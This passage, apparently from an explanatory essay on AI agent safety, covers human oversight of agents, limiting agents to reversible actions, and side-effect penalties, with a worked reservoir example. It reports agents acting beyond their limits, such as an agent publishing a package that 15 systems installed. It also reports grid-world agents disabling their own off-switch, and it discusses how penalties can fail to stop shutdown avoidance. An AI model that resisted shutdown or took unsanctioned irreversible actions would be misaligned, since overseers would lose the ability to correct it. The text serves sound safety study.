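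Auditing a finished run can catch a wrong method like this, but it takes time and comes too late to prevent harm. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word record.

People who watch the work as it happens have time to step in, if they know what to look for. In another task, an agent had to classify the movements of a fly's legs. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so a researcher could tell from a simple graph whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. But the researcher could easily miss a smaller error in the same graph. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

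People can also steer an agent before it starts by setting its permissions and describing the method it should use. This prevents mistakes they can anticipate. But the laboratory's researchers worried that a very detailed prompt would give the agent the solution and leave it only to assemble the pieces. Prescribing the method also rules out better ones, which is a drawback for someone hoping for an unexpected solution.

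Passi and Singh conclude that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. They add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, since people become complacent. The companies that build and deploy agents therefore need to provide readable records and give overseers enough time and authority to act on them.

### Reversible actions

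A limit on irreversible actions requires less foresight, because people can correct the agent's mistakes after seeing them. An agent can edit a copy of a program instead of the original, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. The town can let its agent open a valve that a worker can close again, but not add a chemical that nobody can remove.

Whether people can undo an action's effects depends on what happens before they try. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission on GitHub, but several contestants had already read it and used the technique. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, after 15 systems had installed it. An ambulance agent could restore service to distant farms with one command, but that wouldn't bring back anyone who had died in the meantime. Nobody will reverse an action they don't know about, which is a serious problem if incidents can go unnoticed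 for months.

Limiting an agent to reversible actions rules out some of the most valuable ones, since many good solutions involve a step that can't be undone. Such an agent can't build a second station or publish a flood warning. It could prepare the plans or draft the warning and leave the final step to a person, as long as the delay isn't dangerous.

### Penalties for side effects

The limits so far require someone to list which actions are forbidden, sensitive or irreversible. A penalty for side effects is meant to work without such a list. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed penalizing an agent for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its own. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates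 the reason for the penalty, which is that correcting an agent's objective is futile if its actions have already made the correct goal unachievable.

The designer supplies several auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in situation s and pursued the goal from then on. Later rewards count for slightly less. Let ∅ mean doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

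penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its actual task. Dividing by the sum stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the reservoir agent can get rid of the algae by draining the reservoir, with a reward of 1, or reduce them by pumping air through the water, with a reward of 0.7. The auxiliary goals are supplying water to firefighters, keeping fish and allowing boats, and λ is 0.5. With invented figures, the calculation is:

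| | Do nothing | Drain the reservoir | Pump air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Fish | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Boats | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 8 + 10 + 6 = 24 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 1 − 0.5 · 24/30 = 0.60 | 0.7 − 0.5 · 2/30 ≈ 0.67 |

The penalty makes the agent pump air instead of draining the reservoir, without anyone having to tell it that draining a reservoir is bad. The agent's choice changes when λ is about 0.41.

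Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that planned ahead with the penalty avoided all three, and also passed two tests for perverse incentives. The auxiliary goals were random, and in the crate world as few as five were enough. But the planning agents had perfect models of their worlds, while a real agent would have to estimate every Q from an incomplete model.

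The method can also miss delayed effects. In the off-switch test, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to change the total by only one point. With the discount rate in the experiments, staying on is actually worth about 250 points more than shutting down. A simpler agent that compared only single steps failed this test, while the planning agent passed because it compared longer sequences of actions.

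A penalty that is too large can stop the agent from finishing its task. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every Q-value to zero. The penalty divided by the sum was then exactly 1, so the net reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

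The agent's effects also have to be measured against the right baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, and one version blocked a moving pallet for this reason. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may undo its own good work. One version earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break as it would have without the agent. Turner and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since for an agent driving an ambulance it could mean letting go of the wheel.

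*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the agent works, with formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. It also allows other scores in place of the Q values, but somebody still has to choose scores that reflect the harms that matter.

The penalty blocks good side effects as well as bad ones. Suppose the agent thinks of planting a wetland upstream, which would remove the algae and raise all three auxiliary figures from 10 to 18. The penalty would be 24, the same as for draining the reservoir, so the agent would pump air instead. Penalizing only decreases would fix this, but an agent could then avoid being shut down without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to achieve almost any goal compared with being off.

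The agent could suggest the wetland and let the town decide. But the penalty, strictly applied, also covers the effects of the suggestion, because the town might follow it. The designers would have to exempt suggestions from the penalty and rely on people to judge them.
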